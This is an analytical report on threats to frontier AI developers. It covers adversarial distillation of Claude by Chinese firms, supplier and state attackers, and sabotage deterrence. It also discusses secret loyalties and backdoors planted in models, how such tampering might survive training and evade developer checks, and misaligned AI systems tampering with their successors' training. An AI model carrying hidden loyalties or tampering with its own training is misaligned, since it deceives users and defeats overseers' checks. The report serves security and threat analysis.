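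Banerjee and Aarne warn that the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. News networks have editorial policies that favour certain views, and social media companies decide which posts to remove. A useful test is whether the people who rely on a model can find out whose interests it serves.

| Case | What outsiders could know | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on military use | The Pentagon could read them in the terms and negotiate | Open |
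| Grok's blocking of results about Musk and Trump | Users had to discover it | Undisclosed |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Users could see them in the displayed steps | Unintended, according to xAI |
| A secret loyalty to an executive | Nothing, if it worked | Hidden |

Control over AI systems can be dangerous even when it isn't secret. In Davidson and colleagues' example, everyone at the company knows that the AI systems working as engineers obey management, and that obedience lets the chief executive act without human accomplices. A published rule against secret loyalties would not solve this by itself, because the executive might be able to order an exception. Someone the executive can't dismiss would have to check the training data and code against the published rules.

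## What can rival companies and suppliers do?

A large company can attack an AI developer as a competitor or as a supplier. A competitor has the means and the motive but no access, while a supplier of cloud computing, chips, software or data already has access but makes money from the developer it would be attacking. Some companies are both, such as Google, which competes with Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells access to Claude through its own cloud.

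### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a competitor copy skills from a stronger model without access to its weights. The competitor sends the model a large set of questions or tasks, saves the responses and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It chooses which skills to copy by choosing what to send.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, describes further ways to use the stronger model, which can invent practice problems, correct errors in existing data, or grade the weaker model's attempts during training. Grading is especially useful for hard tasks, because only a very capable model can judge, for example, whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another language.

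Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also counts distillation as authorised when an open model's licence permits it. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

Defences around the weights file don't stop distillation, because a distiller uses the same service as ordinary customers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that 16 million exchanges with Claude came to 150–400 billion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, which is more than RAND's budget for a crime syndicate but a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. The distiller also needs the chips and staff to train a model on what it collects.

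A rival company that sends millions of similar requests needs many accounts because a single customer sending them all would stand out. Chinese companies also need them because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. They get access through resellers that run networks of accounts under false identities and replace each account that Anthropic bans.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign,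 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made similar claims in a letter to Congress on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who was behind it. None of the three companies Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

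In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and given totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

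| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

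The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a company may not need its own accounts to distill a model.

On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic said in an October update that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

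### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

The most contested case is Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released on 16 July and that beat several leading American models at programming. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests K3 was trained on text written by Claude, but the web contains plenty of such text, so the finding doesn't prove that Moonshot ran a campaign to collect it.

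Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its performance to new architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). His denial does not rule out that Moonshot used Claude's answers for part of the training. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3's open release, conceded that distillation could not explain how good the model was. Other researchers complained that the accusers had published no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

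In late September OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, more than 15,000 users had sent similar prompts in a campaign that began on 1 July and grew later that month. OpenAI said nobody had hacked its systems, and it was unsure whether all the users belonged to one group. The article raises the possibility that this material helped to train Moonshot's K3 model. Most of it came too late for that, because the heaviest traffic OpenAI described was on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3 came out.

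### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much they gained from distillation. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. This may be because they copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or because their developers focused on skills that sell.

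CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to pay for distillation if it didn't work. This is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not that it helps a great deal. CNAS also compares the tokens in the February campaigns with the 6.4 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek had used in one stage of R1's post-training. An equal third of the campaigns' tokens would be 8 to 21 times that number, but DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, which would come to less than 4 billion tokens if they were of average length. The July 2026 figures are far higher, so distillation may have become more important to DeepSeek since then. The public evidence still doesn't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

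Unlike stealing the weights, distillation gives a rival only some of the model's skills, and the victim can limit it by blocking accounts or hiding the model's reasoning. But the distiller improves a model of its own design, and can distill again each time the victim releases a better model. Safety measures may not survive either method. A thief can remove them from stolen weights, and Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from it.

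### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

Anthropic called the February campaigns violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It is less clear whether they were legally theft. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says that a trade-secrets case would raise the novel question of whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. It considers computer-fraud charges a better fit, because the distillers allegedly used false credentials to get around access controls. As of June, American export controls did not cover distillation (Osmonbekov 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

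Chinese critics regard distillation as normal engineering. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of distillers three months later. Western critics point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) contrasts Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit by authors.

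The charge of hypocrisy makes the developers less sympathetic, but it does not excuse fraud. A company that bought access under its own name and trained on the model's answers would probably only have broken a contract. Opening accounts with stolen cards, as Anthropic says some resellers did, is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers.

### What suppliers can reach

Cloud hosts have the best access of any supplier. They keep the developer's model weights in their own buildings and employ the people who maintain the machines. Encryption can limit what those employees see, although the host often provides the encryption too. A dishonest host could try to copy the weights, substitute a doctored model or cut off the service. Hosts can also see what customers ask. CNAS notes that when someone uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share it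 with the model's developer.

A company can learn a lot from the requests it runs for other people. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off Claude's answers as its own model's. One request contained surveillance footage from Chengdu, sent by a user who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military. The user had trusted a Chinese supplier with footage that an American company could then view.

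A chip maker has less direct access to the data, but its chips are in every machine that does the training. It designs the chips and writes much of the software that controls them, so it could in principle hide a way to disable them. Secretly copying a model's weights through the chips would be harder, because the weights are a large file that would still have to leave the data centre over a network the operator can monitor.

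On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. (A backdoor in a chip is a hidden means of access or control, unlike a backdoor in a model, which is a trained behaviour.) The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August its security chief, David Reber, added that they had no kill switches either, and that building one in would be a gift to hackers.

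China published no technical evidence, and it had a commercial reason to raise doubts because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But a customer can't fully inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors, so Nvidia's denial is hard to check as well. The best reason to believe the denial is that Nvidia would suffer if it were proved false, because customers all over the world would have to wonder about their own chips. A law that openly required location tracking would be different, because buyers would know about the feature and could refuse the product.

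Data contractors have less technical access but could slip poisoned examples into post-training data. They also learn what a developer is trying to improve, and some work for several competing developers at once.

### When the supplier is only the way in

A supplier can also endanger a developer without intending to. On 26 November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which tracked how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker exported the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers, but did not get into OpenAI's systems or obtain chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. The stolen data was much less sensitive than model weights, but names and email addresses help attackers write convincing phishing emails.

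Criminals value suppliers as targets because one break-in can lead to many victims. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion, broke into one business software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In other intrusions, members of the same network stole a victim's keys to AI services from the victim's software vendors, then used one key for about three weeks.

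A cloud host that might attack its customer adds one large, identifiable company to the possible attackers, but a badly defended analytics firm could let in anyone able to break into it. Many more people may be able to do that than could break into OpenAI directly.

MiniMax may be both a rival and a supplier. According to Anthropic, it set up a shell company that resells access to American models but not to MiniMax's own, and doesn't disclose who owns it. Anthropic infers that the service exists to collect customers' conversations as training data for MiniMax's models.

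### Why firms with the means usually hold back

No public case shows a major cloud host or chip maker stealing a frontier developer's weights or tampering with its models. Such a company would risk lawsuits and criminal charges against its executives, and its other customers would leave. Even a suspected conflict of interest can drive customers away. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors. OpenAI phased out its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to do the same, although nobody had shown that Scale misused their data.

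Competitors often have legal ways to get what they want. They can read a rival's published research, buy a smaller company or hire the rival's researchers. California, where many frontier developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Even a new employee who brings no files has a very valuable sense of which ideas failed, and hiring someone for that carries little legal risk.

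Distillation by Chinese companies suggests what happens when these restraints are weak. Anthropic doesn't sell to them, so they have no lawful access to lose, and American courts can't easily reach their staff. Just Security says they can expect almost no consequences. Milder official penalties may not change this much. The US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and Anthropic still caught it distilling Claude 17 months later. Companies with the means to attack may therefore hold back mainly because they have something to lose. A developer can't assume that a firm outside its market and legal system will behave like Amazon or Nvidia.

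### When does a company act for a state?

A company acts for a state when the state directs or commissions the attack, not when it only approves of the attack or benefits from it later. By this test, the Chinese distillers are commercial rivals on the public evidence. According to CyberScoop, the September advisory said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' view that the government was probably aware of it.

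Three companies used such similar methods in the February campaigns that CNAS suggests the campaigns may have been coordinated. Shared resellers would explain the similarity just as well. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

But the distinction may not last. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with the security services, and Chinese military units already buy systems built on DeepSeek's models. A company could copy the abilities of a rival's model for profit and later have to hand them over to the state. China distrusts Nvidia for a similar reason, since the company has little commercial reason to sabotage its customers but must obey American law.

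## What can governments do that no one else can?

A government can hack, bribe and work through suppliers, as companies and criminals do, but it can also call on spies, courts, customs officers and soldiers. It can prepare for years before it needs results, and its operations don't have to make a profit.

### Means that mostly belong to states

Skilled criminal groups find zero-days too, but states can stockpile them. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, exploited four zero-days in Microsoft Windows to wreck about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted building it.

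In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft, describes how a state can "cheat" to get zero-days. Chinese rules require researchers and organisations with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, and Nevo says the government then passes them to its own hackers.

States can also intercept communications on a larger scale than anyone else. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. Google responded by encrypting the traffic. A developer that moves model weights between sites needs to encrypt them too.

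Recruiting insiders can take a lot of patience but little technology. Cuba recruited Ana Montes in 1984, before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and she spied there for 16 years. She memorised secret documents at work and typed them up at home, so a search of her bag would have found nothing. An insider at an AI company could steal algorithmic insights in the same way.

A state can intercept hardware on its way to the buyer and tamper with it. Other Snowden documents, published in 2014, described NSA staff opening shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the boxes on to the customer.

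Software suppliers offer a similar route. In the SolarWinds operation, which Nevo attributes to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers hid a backdoor in updates that 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose more than 200 valuable targets, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and controlled each intrusion by hand. They had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed.

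Governments can shield the people who carry out attacks for them from prosecution. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers over the theft of data from 500 million Yahoo accounts. One hacker was arrested in Canada, where he lived, and later sentenced to five years in prison in the United States. The other was in Russia, where American authorities could not arrest him.

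Finally, states can openly use force. In 1981 Israeli jets destroyed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad.

Other attackers have some of these means. Private companies sell spyware built on zero-days, and armed groups can attack buildings. But a state can combine several in one operation, for example by using an agent to find out which router a company has ordered and then tampering with it in transit.

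### How many operations can a state run?

RAND estimates that leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. This is hard to check against public figures, because most of the figures RAND cites are old and they measure different things.

| State | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 231 offensive cyber operations by its spy agencies | 2011 |
| North Korea | $400 million to $800 million a year spent on cyber operations, allegedly | 2015 |
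| United States | At least $3.7 billion for military cyber operations, plus $2.6 billion for training | 2020 |
| China | More than 175,000 hackers, by implication | 2023 |

The Chinese figure comes from a remark by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, that China's hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to one. It is a rough inference rather than a count, and Wray was asking Congress for money when he made the remark.

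More recent figures suggest growth. The Pentagon's whole cyber budget request, which includes money for protecting its own networks, rose from $9.6 billion for 2020 to about $14.5 billion for 2025. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, published by The Cipher Brief, cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that China-related cyber activity rose by 150 per cent in 2024, although better detection could account for some of the increase.

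A large state could afford sophisticated operations at the costs RAND estimates. A hundred OC4 operations at the upper limits of the class would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. Five OC5 operations would take 5,000 people and $5 billion, spread over several years. North Korea's entire reported annual budget would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations, but a single OC5 operation could cost more than that budget.

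### Which states qualify?

RAND does not name the states in each class. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published a ranking of countries in 2021, *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*. The study assesses 15 countries in seven areas, including strategy, intelligence, defence and offensive capability, and sorts them into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries |
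|---|---|
| First | United States |
| Second | Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Third | India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea, Vietnam |

The ranking is only a rough guide to who could attack an AI developer. It is based partly on good defences, a strong technology industry and diplomatic influence, none of which an attacker necessarily needs. North Korea is in the lowest tier, yet its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The study also leaves out most countries, including capable ones such as the Netherlands and South Korea, and relies on public evidence to assess secret programmes.

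Rankings of national cyber power depend on how it is measured. The *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranked 30 countries by their governments' apparent goals as well as their capabilities. It put Vietnam eighth and left Israel out of the top ten, although Israel is widely believed to have helped carry out the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program.

Both studies rank the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom near the top. These four and Israel are the most likely candidates for OC5 operations, though nobody outside their governments can confirm that all five belong there. The OC4 group is larger, since RAND's description of it includes "many intelligence agencies across the world". Between 15 and 25 states seems a reasonable guess.

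Ranking governments by their skill in AI would change the order again. Russia could probably run a stolen model, but it has no frontier developer of its own and would struggle to make full use of a stolen training recipe. China has the chips and researchers to do both.

### The developer's own government

In its scores, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state wants to copy the weights in secret. A developer's own government may not need secrecy or even hackers. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

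A government can compel a company to cooperate. In 2013 an American court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over keys that protected all its customers, because the FBI was investigating one of them. Lavabit's owner closed the service, and a secrecy order prevented him from explaining why. No similar order for a frontier model's weights is publicly known, but a secrecy order could keep one hidden.

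A government can also search a company's offices, seize its servers or take over the business. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. Courts can restrain a government, as Judge Lin also did when she struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. A Chinese developer would have much less chance of resisting, because it has a duty to cooperate with the security services.

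A lawful order is not always an attack. If a government openly takes over a developer, customers at least know who controls the model. But a secret order to give the model a hidden loyalty would deceive customers as badly as a chief executive's scheme to do the same, even if the order were legal.

Developers need their government's help against other states, so they can't keep it at a distance. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), argues that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise. But officials who help design a company's defences also learn how to get past them.

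### Allies and host countries

Six of the eight countries in the top two IISS tiers are the United States and its close partners. If an American developer ruled out all friendly governments as possible attackers, only China and Russia would remain from that group.

Friendly governments also spy on each other. The Snowden documents showed that GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, when Britain and Belgium were both in NATO and the European Union. An ally that depends on American AI might want its own copy of a model in case Washington cuts it off. It would have less reason to sabotage the model than a hostile government would, and it could lose access to American intelligence if it were caught. Saudi Arabia, the focus of prosecutors' suspicions about the recordings at OpenAI, is also an American partner.

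A developer that builds a data centre abroad gives the host government powers somewhat like those of its home government. OpenAI planned to take a fifth of a huge complex in the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that OpenAI had not signed a lease more than six months after Iran's strikes in March. If it moves in, the Emirati government will have power over the land, the electricity supply and the people who work there. Encryption could still protect the model weights, but OpenAI would have to trust its equipment much more than it would at home.

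### Why would a state steal or subvert a model?

A stolen model could help a state's armed forces, hackers and AI researchers. The Cipher Brief's article argues that unreleased models are the most valuable targets, because some of them speed up AI research. Stealing one would also let China benefit from American computing power that export controls are meant to deny it.

Recent advances in code-breaking give governments a motive that criminals mostly lack. According to the Free Press Journal, US officials have revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI developed software that can break certain encryption standards. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A state with years of intercepted traffic could get far more from code-breaking software than an ordinary thief could, although US officials said the risk to encryption was not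 yet immediate or widespread.

Subverting a model could be more useful than stealing it if enough people rely on it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario in late 2028 where AI agents write about 95 per cent of new code at top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence subverts one agent, which then adds subtle flaws to software for banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Because the victims install the flawed software themselves, one operation replaces thousands of separate break-ins.

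Simple sabotage aims only to slow a rival down. States have usually sabotaged weapons programmes, as with Stuxnet, or critical infrastructure, as with Triton, malware that targeted industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne did not think AI was yet important enough to either, so they considered simple sabotage unlikely at the capability levels of early 2026. The code-breaking results weaken that argument, since an AI system that can read an enemy's secrets has obvious military value.

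### Would states sabotage a bid for superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case for expecting sabotage. They argue that the only state with superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either prospect would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. Possible methods range from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks on data centres and military strikes on the centres or nearby power plants. If every great power expects this response, none should risk an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

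The argument includes a prediction that states would attack and a claim that the threat would keep the peace. *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the proposed methods amount to a hot war. The post calls it odd that the strategy treats this as the default while dismissing an agreed halt to AI development as unrealistic.

The threat can keep the peace only if each side knows when to attack. A nuclear test is hard to hide, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look from outside like any other large training run, and even its developers may not know what they will get. Spies could partly solve this problem. If Silicon Valley gossip is as reliable as Harris and Harris found, a foreign government may know roughly what the leading companies are planning.

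A strike might also achieve too little, or even backfire. A developer with copies of its weights in several places could resume work elsewhere, so an attacker would have to hit many sites, which would be hard to distinguish from starting a war. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme, and several historians think the strike encouraged this. But a six-month delay could matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons development if the leader were only a few months ahead.

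States can also steal models instead of sabotaging them. A government that could regularly steal the leading model would be less afraid of falling behind, and if it attacked, it could lose the agents and hidden access that made the thefts possible. It would have the most reason to attack when it could no longer steal. Better protection for weights might therefore make sabotage more likely, though that is hardly a reason to leave them unprotected.

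In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They expect threats to come before attacks, and think the right stabilising measures would make the situation safer. Their prediction that a superpower would act is more convincing, because states have attacked weapons programmes that frightened them much less than this would. It is much less certain that the result would be stable, since nuclear deterrence relies on clear evidence of an attack and a response that nobody could survive.

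### Iran's attack on Amazon

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in what the Uptime Institute calls the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon runs US military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

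Damage left one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain still mostly offline more than six months later. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) cites only the Revolutionary Guard and Iranian state-linked media for this claim.

AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that operators design security measures such as guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders. They do not protect against missiles, and AI data centres are easier targets than the sites Iran hit because they tend to be much larger. The Hindustan Times article says they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity.

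However, the strikes are poor evidence for MAIM. Iran was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and it attacked the day after the United States and Israel began bombing it. A government already under attack has much less reason to fear retaliation than one deciding whether to strike first.

### What holds states back

Exposure and retaliation are the most obvious restraints on governments. Banerjee and Aarne expect a state caught attacking American companies to face diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. But the penalties for ordinary spying have been light. After SolarWinds, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (September 2026) reported that hackers whose methods matched those of the Russian group behind SolarWinds had been using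 Claude against Ukrainian officials and soldiers. The hackers misused a model rather than attacking its developer, but their activity suggests that the penalties had not stopped the group from operating.

Sabotage is riskier because the victim may treat it as an act of war. The risk of secretly subverting a model falls in between. The attacker might hope to stay hidden for years, but how angry the victim would be on finding out depends on what the model had done, which the attacker can't fully predict.

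States have reason to use zero-days sparingly, because using one risks losing it. Once defenders discover the flaw, the software's maker can fix it for everyone, and every other operation that relied on it fails. After researchers analysed Stuxnet, Microsoft fixed all four flaws the worm had used. A state may therefore save its best tools for a foreign defence ministry and try phishing on an AI company first.

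States also weigh AI developers against other targets, such as armies, governments and nuclear programmes. If a state can run five OC5 operations at a time, a developer faces one only if it is among that state's five most important targets. Such a high ranking probably seemed far-fetched for an AI developer when ChatGPT came out in 2022, but it is quite plausible for a company whose models can break encryption.

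### Have states attacked AI developers?

In the clearest public case, a failed attack in May 2024, a suspected China-based group emailed some OpenAI employees at their work and personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024). The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem and attached a file that would have given the group control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI said its security systems stopped the messages from reaching work inboxes. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) appears to describe the same campaign and reports fewer than ten targets, all tied to one leading American AI organisation. The emails show that the group was interested in OpenAI but reveal little about what China can do, since RAND considers tricking staff feasible even for lone professionals.

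A second Chinese campaign targeted American AI policy experts rather than AI developers. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how a group called TA419 posed as prominent economists and AI figures in July 2026 to steal the experts' passwords. In February, the group had impersonated a senior Anthropic employee in an email to a think-tank analyst, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). Proofpoint thinks the group wanted to track American AI policy.

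The Cipher Brief's article also mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of its AI designs. That case probably doesn't belong on the list, because the New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The most serious known intrusion into a company that is now a frontier AI developer is Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in January 2010. Hackers whom Google traced to China stole trade secrets from it and other American companies. Wired reported that the intruders had been able to alter source code as well as copy it. Google was not yet a major AI developer, but an attacker would need roughly the same access today to tamper with training code.

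States can also break into networks that are probably better guarded than an AI company's. The Straits Times reports in *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, though China denies it.

The public record contains no confirmed case of a state stealing frontier weights or tampering with a frontier model. States may have succeeded without anyone finding out, as the insiders who spoke to Harris and Harris believed. They may also not have tried very hard, because distillation, published research and hiring provide much of what they want at little risk. Or developers may have detected attacks and kept quiet, since a company gains little from announcing that a foreign intelligence service breached its systems.

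Few incidents would be publicly known in any of these cases. If a state placed an agent at OpenAI in 2023 who goes undetected for 16 years, as Ana Montes did, the public won't find out until 2039.

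## How small is the pool of capable attackers, and does that help the defender?

The narrowing argument follows from the definition of a pool of attackers. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the groups of actors that meet each requirement of an attack, and G is the group that expects to gain from it, the pool contains the actors who are in all of these groups at once:

pool = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ ∩ G.

A further requirement can remove actors or leave the pool as it was, but it can never add any.

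Since this is true by definition, mistakes come from how people apply it. The argument can rank two attacks only if one requires everything the other does and more. Stealing weights and wrecking a data centre require different things, so we can't tell by logic alone which has more potential attackers. The argument also assumes that G stays the same. A secret loyalty is much harder to create than a crude backdoor, but it could be worth far more, so it may attract actors who would never bother with the backdoor.

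Treating related requirements as independent can also make a pool seem smaller than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 can train AI models and one in a million has access to a frontier developer's training data. Multiplying the two fractions gives one person in 10 billion, or less than one person on Earth. But nearly everyone with that access works in AI and knows how to train models, so the real number would be close to 8,000. Partnerships, such as one between an engineer and a rival firm, enlarge the pool further.

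### Who could instil a secret loyalty?

Giving a model a lasting secret loyalty is the most demanding attack, so it should have one of the smallest pools of capable attackers. The attacker has to know how to train a large model, or employ people who do. That rules out most people with a political cause or a grudge, but leaves many universities, technology companies, governments and individual researchers.

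Most of those candidates lack the necessary access. Few people outside a frontier developer can access its private training data or weights, which leaves its staff and leaders, some suppliers, and states that can recruit an employee or break in. This assumes Banerjee and Aarne are right to doubt that poisoned public data could produce anything as precise as a sophisticated loyalty. If they are wrong, anyone who can publish online has the access needed.

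The loyalty then has to survive later training and get past the developer's checks. Banerjee thinks a single researcher would need a lot of help from AI to do this. If so, the pool shrinks to organisations with a team of specialists and people who can direct a developer's best models.

Finally, the attacker has to expect a gain that justifies the risk. Most employees would gain nothing, and a cloud host would endanger its whole business. Banerjee and Aarne leave out most criminals for the same reason, although they describe one way a criminal could profit. If investment firms relied on a model for trading advice, a criminal could buy certain shares and then bias the model in their favour. They think this would be too awkward to be worthwhile, because nobody could predict how far the model would move the market, regulators watch for unusual trades, and simpler frauds pay well. That seems right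 for now, but the scheme would become more attractive if a few models guided much of the trading in a market.

Banerjee and Aarne rank states first because states have strategic reasons, plenty of money and a record of sabotage. They consider terrorists and insiders moderately likely to try, but expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. Their judgements cover every kind of tampering. If we consider only secret loyalties, terrorists would probably drop out at the first step.

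Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI systems, which might tamper with the training of their successors to pass on their own goals. Such a system would not be working for anyone on a list of human suspects.

In his essay on secretly loyal AIs, Banerjee counts the people such an AI might serve, who may not do the tampering themselves. He estimates that about 25 deserve high priority. They are the leaders of AI companies, senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse a loyal model. Including all the technical insiders at frontier developers would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 more, whom he considers low priority.

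Banerjee doesn't list names, and 25 looks low. Two leaders from each of eight developers would make up 16 of the 25, leaving nine for all the governments. His categories also omit rival firms, billionaires and political movements, whereas *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts any identifiable actor with the resources and motivation, including corporations. The figure is more useful as a guide to whom to check first than as an estimate of the whole pool.

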